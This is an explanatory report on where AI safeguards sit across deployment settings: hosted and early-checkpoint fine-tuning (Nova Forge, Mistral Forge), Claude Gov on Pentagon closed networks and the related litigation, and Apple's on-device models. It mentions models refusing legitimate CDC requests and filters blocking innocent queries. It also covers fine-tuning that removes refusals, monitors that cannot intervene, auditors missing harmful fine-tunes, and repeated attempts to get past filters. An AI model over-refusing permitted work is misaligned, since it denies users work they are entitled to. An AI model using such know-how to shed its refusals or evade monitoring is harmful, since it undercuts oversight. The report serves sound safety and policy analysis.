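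Some customers suspected other motives. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one wondered whether OpenAI was saving money. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a participant suggested that it was short of computing power. Neither offered evidence. According to Sawers, OpenAI's account fits what several practitioners have said or written publicly. For example, Laurie Voss of the software company Arize argued that a few specialist firms were training models more than ever, while most others had shifted their effort to the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

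The withdrawal will affect safety even if safety wasn't the reason for it. Fewer people will be able to retrain OpenAI's hosted models, so there will be fewer chances to remove the models' refusals. But a customer that still needs a custom model may switch to an open-weight model. If it trains that model on its own machines, no provider screens the data, tests the result or monitors its use.

### What other providers offer

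Google, Microsoft and Amazon continued to offer managed fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. They differ in which models customers can train and, as far as their published rules show, in how the checks work.

| Service | Models customers can train | Where the trained model goes | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro, as of November 2025 | Stays on Google's cloud | Safety measures in place, according to the Future of Life Institute |
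| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers | Stays on Microsoft's cloud | Fixed tests of the data and the finished model |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, as of November 2025 | Stays on Amazon's cloud | Safety measures in place, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Open-weight models | The customer can download it | The company may monitor but does not have to |

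Microsoft is also changing its list of models that customers can fine-tune. It gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and promised existing customers that they could keep training until at least the end of September. Models they have already trained can run until 31 March 2027.

Tinker, made by the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, differs from the others because customers can take the weights elsewhere. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a service that manages the processors and saves the checkpoints, while the customer controls training through short pieces of code. Customers can train models ranging from small ones to Qwen-235B-A22B, a Chinese model with 235 billion weights.

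Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, makes the customer responsible for its training data. The company may review customers' activity and content, by machine or by hand, but does not have to. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. Customers may download the weights of certain open models, along with any changes they have made to them.

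While training runs on Tinker, the company can observe and stop it. After a customer downloads the model, suspending their account stops further training but doesn't affect the downloaded copy. Tinker makes large-scale training easier to access, but it doesn't release any secret weights, because the original open model was already available to anyone. Someone assessing a model trained there should not assume that anyone reviewed the data, and should treat the downloaded result as a modified open model.

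Thinking Machines also has its own models, and the terms don't allow customers to download those without its written agreement. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers weights that the company chooses to make available, including modified versions. The policy forbids removing a model's safety measures to do something it prohibits. Under the terms for the company's free research API, customers can't train or download its models at all. A single company can therefore offer a closed API, hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights with different safeguards for each, so anyone making a safety claim about "its models" needs to specify which arrangement the claim covers.

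### Starting from an unfinished model

Most hosted fine-tuning starts from a finished assistant that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. A newer type of service lets customers start earlier in training. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one, Nova Forge, which gives customers checkpoints of its Nova models from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late to give a model deep knowledge of a specialised field. But an early model trained on the customer's data alone tends to lose its general abilities. Nova Forge lets customers mix their data with data Amazon has selected, which AWS says helps preserve those abilities and the model's safety.

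The starting point determines how much safety training the customer has to provide.

| Starting checkpoint | What the model has usually learned | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Language and general knowledge | Teach it the specialist subject, how to act as an assistant and what to refuse |
| After mid-training | The same, with some abilities strengthened | Teach it how to act as an assistant and what to refuse |
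| After post-training | How to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | Check that further training has not weakened its refusals |

The customer's commercial interest can conflict with safety. AWS recommends the pretrained checkpoint to customers with large amounts of raw data, because a model at that stage is best at learning new subjects. The model has also had the least safety training at that stage. A drug company that starts there might get a better chemistry model than it would from a finished assistant, but it would also have to teach the model which requests for chemical help to refuse.

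Mixing in Amazon's data can help a finished model keep its refusals, but a pretrained model has none to keep. Amazon's selected data includes worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could teach refusals if enough of them show a model declining dangerous requests. A buyer should ask Amazon whether they do. Good data also may not fully offset bad data. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, which is reassuring about a broad mixture, but didn't always eliminate it.

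Starting from an early checkpoint also lets a Nova Forge customer influence the model's dispositions, for better or worse and possibly without meaning to. Tice and colleagues found that these dispositions can outlast post-training.

Amazon keeps some control over who can use Nova Forge. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* explains that customers must request a subscription and wait for the Nova team to approve it. Some customers can also adjust the content moderation controls for two models, Nova Lite 1.0 and Nova Pro 1.0, by asking an Amazon account manager, who considers whether the business is suitable. Amazon still keeps what it calls essential safeguards in place. There are good reasons to allow such changes. For example, Reddit uses Nova Forge to build a model that moderates posts, and a moderation model would be useless if it refused to process abusive text.

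The reward in reinforcement learning can come from the customer's own systems. AWS's examples are chemistry software that scores molecular designs and a robotics simulation that penalises collisions. Amazon might see only the scores these systems return. A high score shows that the model did what the customer wanted, but Amazon can't judge whether that was safe without knowing how the system calculated the score.

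When training ends, the customer can import the model into Amazon Bedrock and run it there as a private model. Amazon still operates the machines and can stop serving the model. AWS says customers' data and custom models stay in their own AWS accounts. This reassures customers about confidentiality, but judging the model's safety also requires knowing whether Amazon inspects the training data or the finished model.

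AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* adds that customers can get new Nova models before they are widely available. Those customers start changing a model before the public has had much chance to find its faults, so they have less outside evidence to rely on. They should ask Amazon for its test results on the exact checkpoint they receive.

### Mistral Forge and the question of who tests

The French developer Mistral AI offers a similarly named service, Mistral Forge, with potentially much less oversight. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that it covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the training methods that Mistral developed for its own models. A customer can train on Mistral's computers or in its own data centre. Mistral's head of product, Elisa Salamanca, told VentureBeat that Mistral doesn't see any of the data when customers use their own data centres.

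This secrecy is the main attraction for a hedge fund or defence laboratory. It also removes two of the safeguards, because Mistral can't screen the customer's data or monitor the training run. Mistral charges these customers a licence fee and can also supply scientists to work with their staff. Those scientists might notice a problem, but the service is optional and they only know what the customer shows them.

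Mistral AI also provides alignment tools, including training on human preferences and ways to make a model follow an organisation's policies and roles. The finished model can run on the customer's premises, in a cloud or on a device. One customer, the Singapore government agency HTX, has fine-tuned existing models and pretrained its own series, Phoenix, on material relevant to its work. A customer that does this has most of an original developer's powers and most of its safety work to do.

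Neither AWS's launch post nor its access guide describes a safety test that Amazon requires a Nova Forge model to pass before deployment, though both mention tools that help the customer configure safeguards. Mistral Forge lets customers test models against internal benchmarks before putting them into service, according to VentureBeat. One hedge fund used Forge to create benchmarks for its private programming language, then trained a model to do well on them. This is a sensible way to test programming ability, but it doesn't show what the model will refuse.

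The customer may be the only party that tests the complete model. It can't rely on Amazon's or Mistral's test results for their finished assistants, because its model never went through the same post-training. The customer may also have given the model knowledge that the developer's version lacked. It therefore needs to test for dangerous abilities as well as refusals, using the documents, tools and instructions the model will have once deployed.

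Testers usually compare the model before and after training, but this is less helpful when the original is a pretrained checkpoint. Egler and colleagues assumed that the original model had already had safety training and was harmless, so their agent looked for harm that fine-tuning had introduced. A pretrained checkpoint doesn't provide that baseline. If both the original and the customised model answer a dangerous question, the comparison shows no deterioration, even though neither is safe to deploy as an assistant. The tester therefore needs a fixed standard for acceptable behaviour.

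The people who trained the model also shouldn't be its only testers, since they have a project to finish and may test mainly for problems they already expect. The customer could use a separate internal team or hire an outside one. Its contract with Amazon or Mistral could specify who will test the model, what data they may see and who can delay the launch if the model fails. These terms are easiest to settle before training begins, while the provider can still refuse to supply the checkpoint.

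## When a model is installed in a customer's closed network

Some customers run a developer's unpublished model on machines that the developer cannot reach, which may be in the customer's own building or in a sealed-off part of a cloud. An army or a bank may want this to protect its secrets, since the developer never sees the requests. But the developer also loses the logs, account bans, filter updates and remote shutdown that protect a closed API.

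The developer keeps some influence. The model retains the refusals and gaps in knowledge it acquired in training, unless the customer can retrain it. The developer's pre-delivery tests remain useful if the customer runs the same weights with similar instructions and tools. The contract still limits what the customer may do, and the developer can decide whether to supply the next version. The customer becomes partly responsible for keeping the weights secret, and anyone who steals them can use them like open weights.

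### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

A lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed public account of such an installation. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's models since 2024. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The table compares Claude Gov with commercial Claude and draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

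| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained-in behaviour** | Present | Present, in a version tailored to government work |
| **Real-time monitoring** | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene |
| **Logs** | Anthropic can usually see them | Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores |
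| **Usage policy** | Anthropic can enforce it by blocking requests or closing accounts | Anthropic can enforce it only through the contract |
| **Shutdown** | Anthropic can cut off the service | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| **New versions** | Anthropic releases them | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test them, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy them |

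Claude Gov has a monitor, but it can't block anything, and its results don't reach the company that would know how to interpret them. A claim that "safety monitoring remains in place" would be true but would omit these limits.

Trained-in behaviour is the only safeguard in the table that can stop a request on the Pentagon's machines, but it can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. In a closed network, a similar fix might have to wait for a new model.

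### The disagreement over permitted uses

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

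Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law.

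On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is a danger.

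Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The designation became formal on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

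### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.

On 22 April, Anthropic answered in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running in classified military networks, Newsday reported. In *Anthropic*, Axios summarised the filing as a claim that the company has no visibility, no technical control and no "kill switch" after deployment. Readers can check much of this against the record from the parallel case in California.

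| Question | What the California record establishes | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic shut down or alter a deployed model? | No. The government offered no evidence that it could | Little. The government now stresses other risks |
| Can Anthropic see what the Pentagon asks Claude? | No | Nothing of substance |
| Could a new version contain hidden changes? | The Pentagon tests each version before using it | The government fears a "poisoned" update; Anthropic maintains that existing tests would catch one |
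| Did Anthropic want to approve operations? | It sought no restrictions beyond its usage policy | Michael recalls being told that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception |
| Did Anthropic object to an operation? | An executive asked a Pentagon supplier about one; Amodei then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection | The government regards the question as a sign of hostility |

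The technical findings rest on statements by two senior Anthropic employees, which the government did not rebut. No independent inspector described the system to the court. But the Pentagon runs these machines and had strong reason to present any contrary evidence it had, so its silence is good evidence that there was no remote shutdown.

The government's argument also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

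The finding covers models running on the Pentagon's own systems. If a defence contractor uses ordinary Claude through Anthropic's closed API, Anthropic can cut off its account. To judge a claim that Claude has no kill switch, a reader therefore needs to know which installation it describes.

### Withdrawing the next version

At the hearing on 19 May, the government still argued that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

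This argument is stronger when applied to future models. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. If Anthropic declined to supply a new model, the installed copy would keep working, but the Pentagon would fall behind in a field where models improve every few months. One of the judges, Gregory Katsas, suggested that it mattered little whether the risk lay in the current model or in the one the military would need three months later.

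Refusing to supply a new version gives the developer some leverage over a period of months, but none during an operation. That leverage is also weaker against a government than against an ordinary customer, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed.

Katsas and a second judge, Neomi Rao, also worried that nobody could fully predict the model's behavior. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon tests new versions by giving them prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing their answers with those of other models and people. These tests can miss a change designed to stay hidden. In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, an auditor that could only question the models missed nearly all the harmful fine-tunes.

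That experiment gives the Pentagon a reason to want more from any supplier than a set of test prompts, such as access to the training data or to records of what changed between versions. It concerned deliberate attacks by customers, so it is not evidence that Anthropic would attempt one. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

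### Two rulings and a pending petition

The two cases concern different laws. The California case concerns a law that lets the government exclude a supplier because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the court ruled that this language refers to covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

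On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 procurement law that refers to "any person" and covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found ample support for the Pentagon's decision that did not depend on a kill switch. He noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The question about the military operation had made the Pentagon even less sure that Claude would perform as needed.

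The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing, Henderson had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

When a model moves into a closed network, its trained-in refusals are the developer's main remaining protection against misuse. The majority's reasoning lets the Pentagon treat those refusals as contributing to a security risk, so any developer that wants defence work has a reason to remove them, or at least to agree on each one with the customer beforehand. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

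On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Unless the full court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it.

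### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. OpenAI says the agreement includes three protections: the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, OpenAI keeps its own safety systems in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. Each could give OpenAI some power to intervene, but how much depends on the details.

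The cloud-only term should keep the model off drones and missiles that have to work without a connection, which makes some kinds of autonomous weapon harder to build with it. But the term only restricts where the model runs, and doesn't by itself let OpenAI see or stop what the model is used for. Cloud providers also helped deploy Claude on the Pentagon's systems, yet Anthropic had no access there. OpenAI's ability to see or stop uses of its model depends on whether it operates the part of the cloud where the model runs.

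The safety systems could be the strongest of the three protections. If OpenAI can run a filter that blocks requests and update it without the Pentagon's permission, the company keeps much of the control it has over a closed API. It would have almost none of that control with a system like Claude Gov's monitor, which scores prompts and sends the scores to someone else. Some prohibited uses would be hard to detect even with a good filter. A request to match names against phone records could be part of a lawful investigation or of mass surveillance, and the text alone may not be enough to tell which.

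Staff with security clearance can observe misuse if they are allowed to read the requests and ask about their purpose. They can stop it only if the agreement lets them suspend a user or take the model offline. An engineer whose job is to keep the service running can do neither. Staff who can read classified requests may also be unable to tell colleagues without clearance what they have seen.

Amodei told Anthropic's employees in an internal memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost its own contract, so Amodei is not a neutral judge, and the California court did not examine his claim. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. If that is also true of OpenAI, its filters and staff can catch errors and misuse by individual users but can't block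 a use that the Pentagon insists on. Otherwise, OpenAI has the kind of control that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

If OpenAI's filter blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, whoever can override the filter has the final say. Someone with access to the full agreement could find out who that is.

### Private installation for businesses

A business that installs a model privately loses the same outside safeguards and is usually less able to replace them. The Pentagon has its own testers and can reject a new version. A regional hospital may have a few engineers who have never tested an AI model for dangerous behaviour. The hospital gains confidentiality, but it has to provide the filters, keep the logs and decide when to cut off staff who misuse the model.

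A "private" installation can mean that the customer receives readable weights and can train the model to stop refusing requests, or that the supplier provides a locked system that the customer can run but not alter. Some software also needs a periodic licence check, which lets the supplier stop it even inside a closed network. The customer can check for this by disconnecting a test copy from the internet and seeing what continues to work, and for how long.

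The supplier's tests are also most likely to go out of date in a closed network. The customer may retrain the model where the supplier cannot see it, as Mistral Forge allows, or connect it to patient records or a payments system that the supplier did not test it with. The contract should identify the exact version the supplier tested, how long the supplier will provide corrected versions, and how it will tell customers about faults it discovers after delivery.

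### Updates and logs that both sides accept

An army has good reason to want a model that nobody outside can alter during an operation, because a change that improves the model on average could still break a procedure that soldiers have practised. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the California court for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who backed the government in the Washington case, also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, goes further, arguing that the Pentagon must have the rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems whether or not the supplier takes part.

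The developer's case is that it knows the model better than the customer does. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and where they fail. A developer also keeps learning about a model after delivery, from its own research and from other customers. If it finds a serious fault, it will want to correct every copy, including those it can't reach.

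When the problem is a fault, updates that both the developer and the customer approve can largely reconcile these aims. The Pentagon already has part of this arrangement, because it tests every new version of Claude before putting it into use. The developer would also have to report faults and supply corrections for an agreed period. The customer could postpone any update during an operation and keep the previous version in case the new one performed badly.

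Suppose a developer discovers that its model confuses two formats for map coordinates. It warns the customer the same day, and the customer stops using the model for that task. The corrected version arrives three weeks later, and the customer tests it, then installs it after the operation ends. Nobody has changed the model without the customer's consent, but the faulty version stays in use for other tasks in the meantime, and the customer has to trust the developer's account of what the fault affects.

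Faults that appear only in the customer's work are harder to deal with, because the developer never learns of them. Sharing logs could help. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, so the Pentagon could pass on weekly totals without revealing the prompts. If the totals rose sharply, Anthropic staff with clearances could read the flagged cases inside the network. This would resemble the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed for businesses with strict privacy rules. The customer would still control what the developer sees, so a cleared reviewer who works for neither side would make the reports more credible.

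These arrangements offer much less protection against misuse that the customer has authorised. A government that wants to use a model for mass surveillance has no reason to approve an update that prevents it, and may leave that work out of the shared logs. If the developer learned of a breach, it could sue or withhold the next version, but the installed copy would keep running. Requiring the developer to approve each use would give it more control, but a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael raised this objection to the exceptions discussed in December 2025. A developer that considers a use unacceptable therefore has to address that use before it delivers the model.

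## When the model runs on a phone or laptop

A language model can get onto a phone or laptop in two ways, which give control to different parties. The maker of the operating system can build one in, so that apps send it requests but never handle the weights. Or an app or a user can install an open model. People tend to group both under "on-device AI" because both can answer without an internet connection.

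The table compares Apple's built-in model with Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Meta released versions with 1 billion and 3 billion weights for personal devices (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

| Power | Apple's built-in model | Llama 3.2 inside an app | Llama 3.2 installed by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change** | Apple | App maker | User |
| **Observe** | User; app maker, if its app reports back; Apple, in outline only | User; app maker, if its app reports back | User |
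| **Stop** | Apple, by update; app maker, within its app; user | App maker, by update; user | User |
| **Replace** | Apple, by operating-system update | App maker, by app update | User |

Meta doesn't appear in the table because it can publish a better Llama but can't put it on anyone's phone.

### What Apple and Google each contributed

Apple announced its third generation of models in June 2026. It describes five models, which it says were "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Three run on servers, and the other two, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. According to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*, the only phones that can run AFM 3 Core Advanced are the iPhone 17 Pro and later models.

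In January, Apple and Google promised in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple models would be based on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and on Google's cloud technology. In June, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that Apple had refined four of the five models using outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models, according to a transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. This is distillation, done with Google's cooperation.

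Observers disagree about what else Google supplied. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) took Subramanya to mean that Google's contribution was distillation and that Apple had not adopted Gemini wholesale. According to 9to5Mac, Jason Cross of Macworld concluded that the same four models are customised versions of Gemini.

*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examined Core Advanced from the outside and found that it splits text into tokens using the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open Google model. We would expect this if Apple had started from a Google model. But a shared vocabulary also makes it easier to train one model to imitate another, so the finding doesn't settle whether Apple did.

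| Stage | What Apple has described | What the two companies' announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | All five models shared an initial foundation; Apple expanded pretraining on cloud TPUs, a type of chip Google designs | Whether that foundation was a Gemini model, and who trained it |
| **Specialisation** | The models then diverged, adding abilities such as audio, image understanding and long documents | Which company did this work, and on what data |
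| **Post-training** | Worked examples, several rounds of reinforcement learning and safety training in many languages; Gemini outputs for four models | Whether those outputs taught the models what to refuse |
| **Compression** | Apple shrank the models to suit Apple or NVIDIA chips | How compression affected refusals |

The first row matters most for safety, because filtering pretraining data produces the most durable gaps in a model's knowledge. Apple lists the broad types of data it used, including public, licensed and synthetic material, but doesn't mention removing dangerous subjects. Its published scores cover qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. It reports "significant progress" on safety but gives no figures. Their small size is therefore the only public evidence that these models lack a particular dangerous ability.

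Google's part in training doesn't appear to give it any control over the installed models, which Apple distributes and updates. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said Apple uses neither the models Google offers its own customers nor the infrastructure Google uses to deliver them.

### How apps use the built-in model

App makers send requests through Apple's Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools. Simon traced a request on a Mac and found that a system service passes it to two separate processes. One holds two safety models of 300 million weights each, whose names suggest that they screen text and images. The other runs the main model. The Mac's system log also contains a reference to a list of tokens that the model may not output.

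These filters are external safeguards, but they come with the model and are hard to remove. Someone who installs open weights can leave a filter out, but an app maker using Apple's model can't, because the app can reach the weights only through the operating system. The protection is therefore only as strong as the device's security. Simon also points out that Apple can update the safety models without changing the main one.

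The filters sometimes block innocent requests. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone building a snooker app on a test version of iOS 27 reported that the filters blocked the question "Tell me about Judd Trump" as potentially unsafe. Judd Trump is a professional snooker player. Apple offers a looser setting for some tasks, which solved the problem when the app asked for ordinary text. According to another developer, in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, that setting doesn't apply to requests for structured data, such as a record with fixed fields.

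Apple also imposes rules by contract. The licence clause quoted in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires app makers to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and maintain their own "reasonable guardrails". Apple revised its terms for the framework after June 2026, according to AppleMagazine.

On a Mac, the software allows more than the contract does. Simon notes that any script can call the model with a short command, `fm respond`. The legal notice for that tool forbids programmatic use of Apple's models except where Apple expressly permits it. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asked Apple whether this ruled out a product that would use the tool's local server, which would have answered the product's requests whether or not the notice allowed them.

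### Adapters, and their end in iOS 27

Until iOS 27, app makers could also train the built-in model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. An adapter takes up about 160 MB, and app makers could train one on a Mac with 32 GB of memory.

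Anyone in Apple's developer programme could train and test an adapter, but they needed Apple's special permission to put one in a released app. Apple (2025) limited adapters to purposes that its acceptable-use requirements allow. Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so app makers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model, and keep several adapters available for customers on different systems.

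This arrangement gave app makers some of the power that hosted fine-tuning gives customers, with less supervision, because they trained adapters on their own machines, where Apple couldn't screen the data. Fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples had been enough to override many of the guardrails on a model hosted by OpenAI, and Apple recommended far more examples than that for even a basic task. Apple did advise app makers to test their adapters for safety, and an adapter for the main model leaves separate safety models unchanged.

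Apple has withdrawn the option. Its last training toolkit doesn't work with iOS 27 or the matching version of macOS. When a developer asked for a new one in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Simon says Apple still uses adapters for its own features, and guesses that outside adapters would have broken with every update.

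As with OpenAI's withdrawal of hosted fine-tuning, the effect on safety could be good or bad. App makers can no longer use training to remove the built-in model's refusals. But a reply in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit* directs developers who want more customisation to Core AI, Apple's framework for running an app maker's own models on the device (Apple, 2026). An app maker that uses Core AI to switch to an open model can retrain it freely and must supply its own filters.

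### Correcting a model through system updates

Apple corrects the built-in model by updating the operating system. Its *Foundation Models updates* records that Apple released a model better at following instructions and using tools with iOS 26.4 in February 2026. Apple also changed the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests. iOS 27 brought another new model and further guardrail changes.

A correction reaches only the devices that install it. Someone who stays on iOS 26.3 keeps the earlier model, including any fault Apple has since fixed. Updates are therefore a weaker safeguard than replacing a model behind a closed API, where the developer can switch every customer at once. But they are much stronger than anything available for an open model, because the user only has to agree to install the update and doesn't need to know that the model has a fault.

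The same update can break an app. Suppose a landlord's app uses the model to mark tenants' messages as urgent or routine, and its maker has tuned the instructions until the model reliably marks gas leaks as urgent. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Apple warns app makers to retest their prompts after each model change and, if necessary, keep separate prompts for each version. App makers can't stay on the old model, because a user's device switches to the new one when the user updates.

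A test on one phone also won't cover every customer. In the same week, some customers may have iOS 26.4 and others iOS 27, and only the newest devices can run Core Advanced. The app maker may get no warning that the model's behaviour has changed. Around the release of iOS 26.5, requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to fail, and the developer who wrote about structured data learned of it from users' complaints.

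An update can also loosen safeguards. The February change was meant to make the guardrails block less, which was reasonable if they had been blocking mentions of snooker players, but a safety test from January would not show how the new filters treat harmful requests. A company that relies on the built-in model should record the system version it tested and repeat the test after an update.

Users also have reasons to want control. In macOS 27, Apple removed the single switch that turned off all its AI features, MacRumors reported, and an independent programmer responded with a tool that deletes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again.

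### What Apple can't see

When a request stays on the device, Apple can't read it. That protects the privacy of a user who asks about an illness or a debt. It also removes the monitoring that developers of closed APIs use to find misuse. Someone could try hundreds of variations on a harmful request until one got past the filters, and Apple would have no log of the failed attempts.

Apple does collect some information about requests to its assistant, Siri. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, updated in October 2026, this includes the category of each request, whether Siri completed it, and technical details of the device. Apple may keep the information for up to two years. It attaches a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account. Apple can therefore notice that a feature fails more often after an update, but it would find it very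 hard to recognise that one person had spent a day attacking the model.

Users can choose to share more, including the text and audio of their conversations, which Apple may then review. This should help Apple find ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor way to find deliberate misuse, because people who misuse a model are unlikely to share their conversations.

The option also qualifies Apple's statement in June that it did not use people's interactions to train its foundation models. MacRumors found that, by October, Apple was asking users of a test version of its television software to let it collect their interactions to "help improve foundation models and Siri". The two are compatible if the June statement describes the default, but a user who agrees to share data shouldn't assume that the statement still covers that data.

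### Private Cloud Compute

When a request is too demanding for the device, software on the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running larger models on servers. Federighi said that the system never stores requests and that nobody, including Apple, can read them.

Private Cloud Compute resembles a closed API in who controls the weights. Users and app makers never hold the model, so they can't retrain it, and Apple can replace it for everyone without waiting for them to update. App makers need Apple's permission to use it. But Apple gives up the ability to observe how the model is used. That makes Private Cloud Compute stricter than the privacy schemes Anthropic and OpenAI have developed for businesses, which still produce logs or a safety signal.

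Apple can still run automatic filters on each request while processing it. It can also limit how often each person uses the service without reading their requests. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) says that users get a daily allowance, which is larger for iCloud+ subscribers. If each attempt to get past the filters has an independent 1% chance of success, someone limited to 30 attempts a day has about a 26% chance of succeeding on the first day (1 − 0.99³⁰), compared with 95% for someone who can make 300. The limited attacker needs ten days to reach 95%. The limit therefore delays the attacker, but without logs Apple has little means of catching them in that time.

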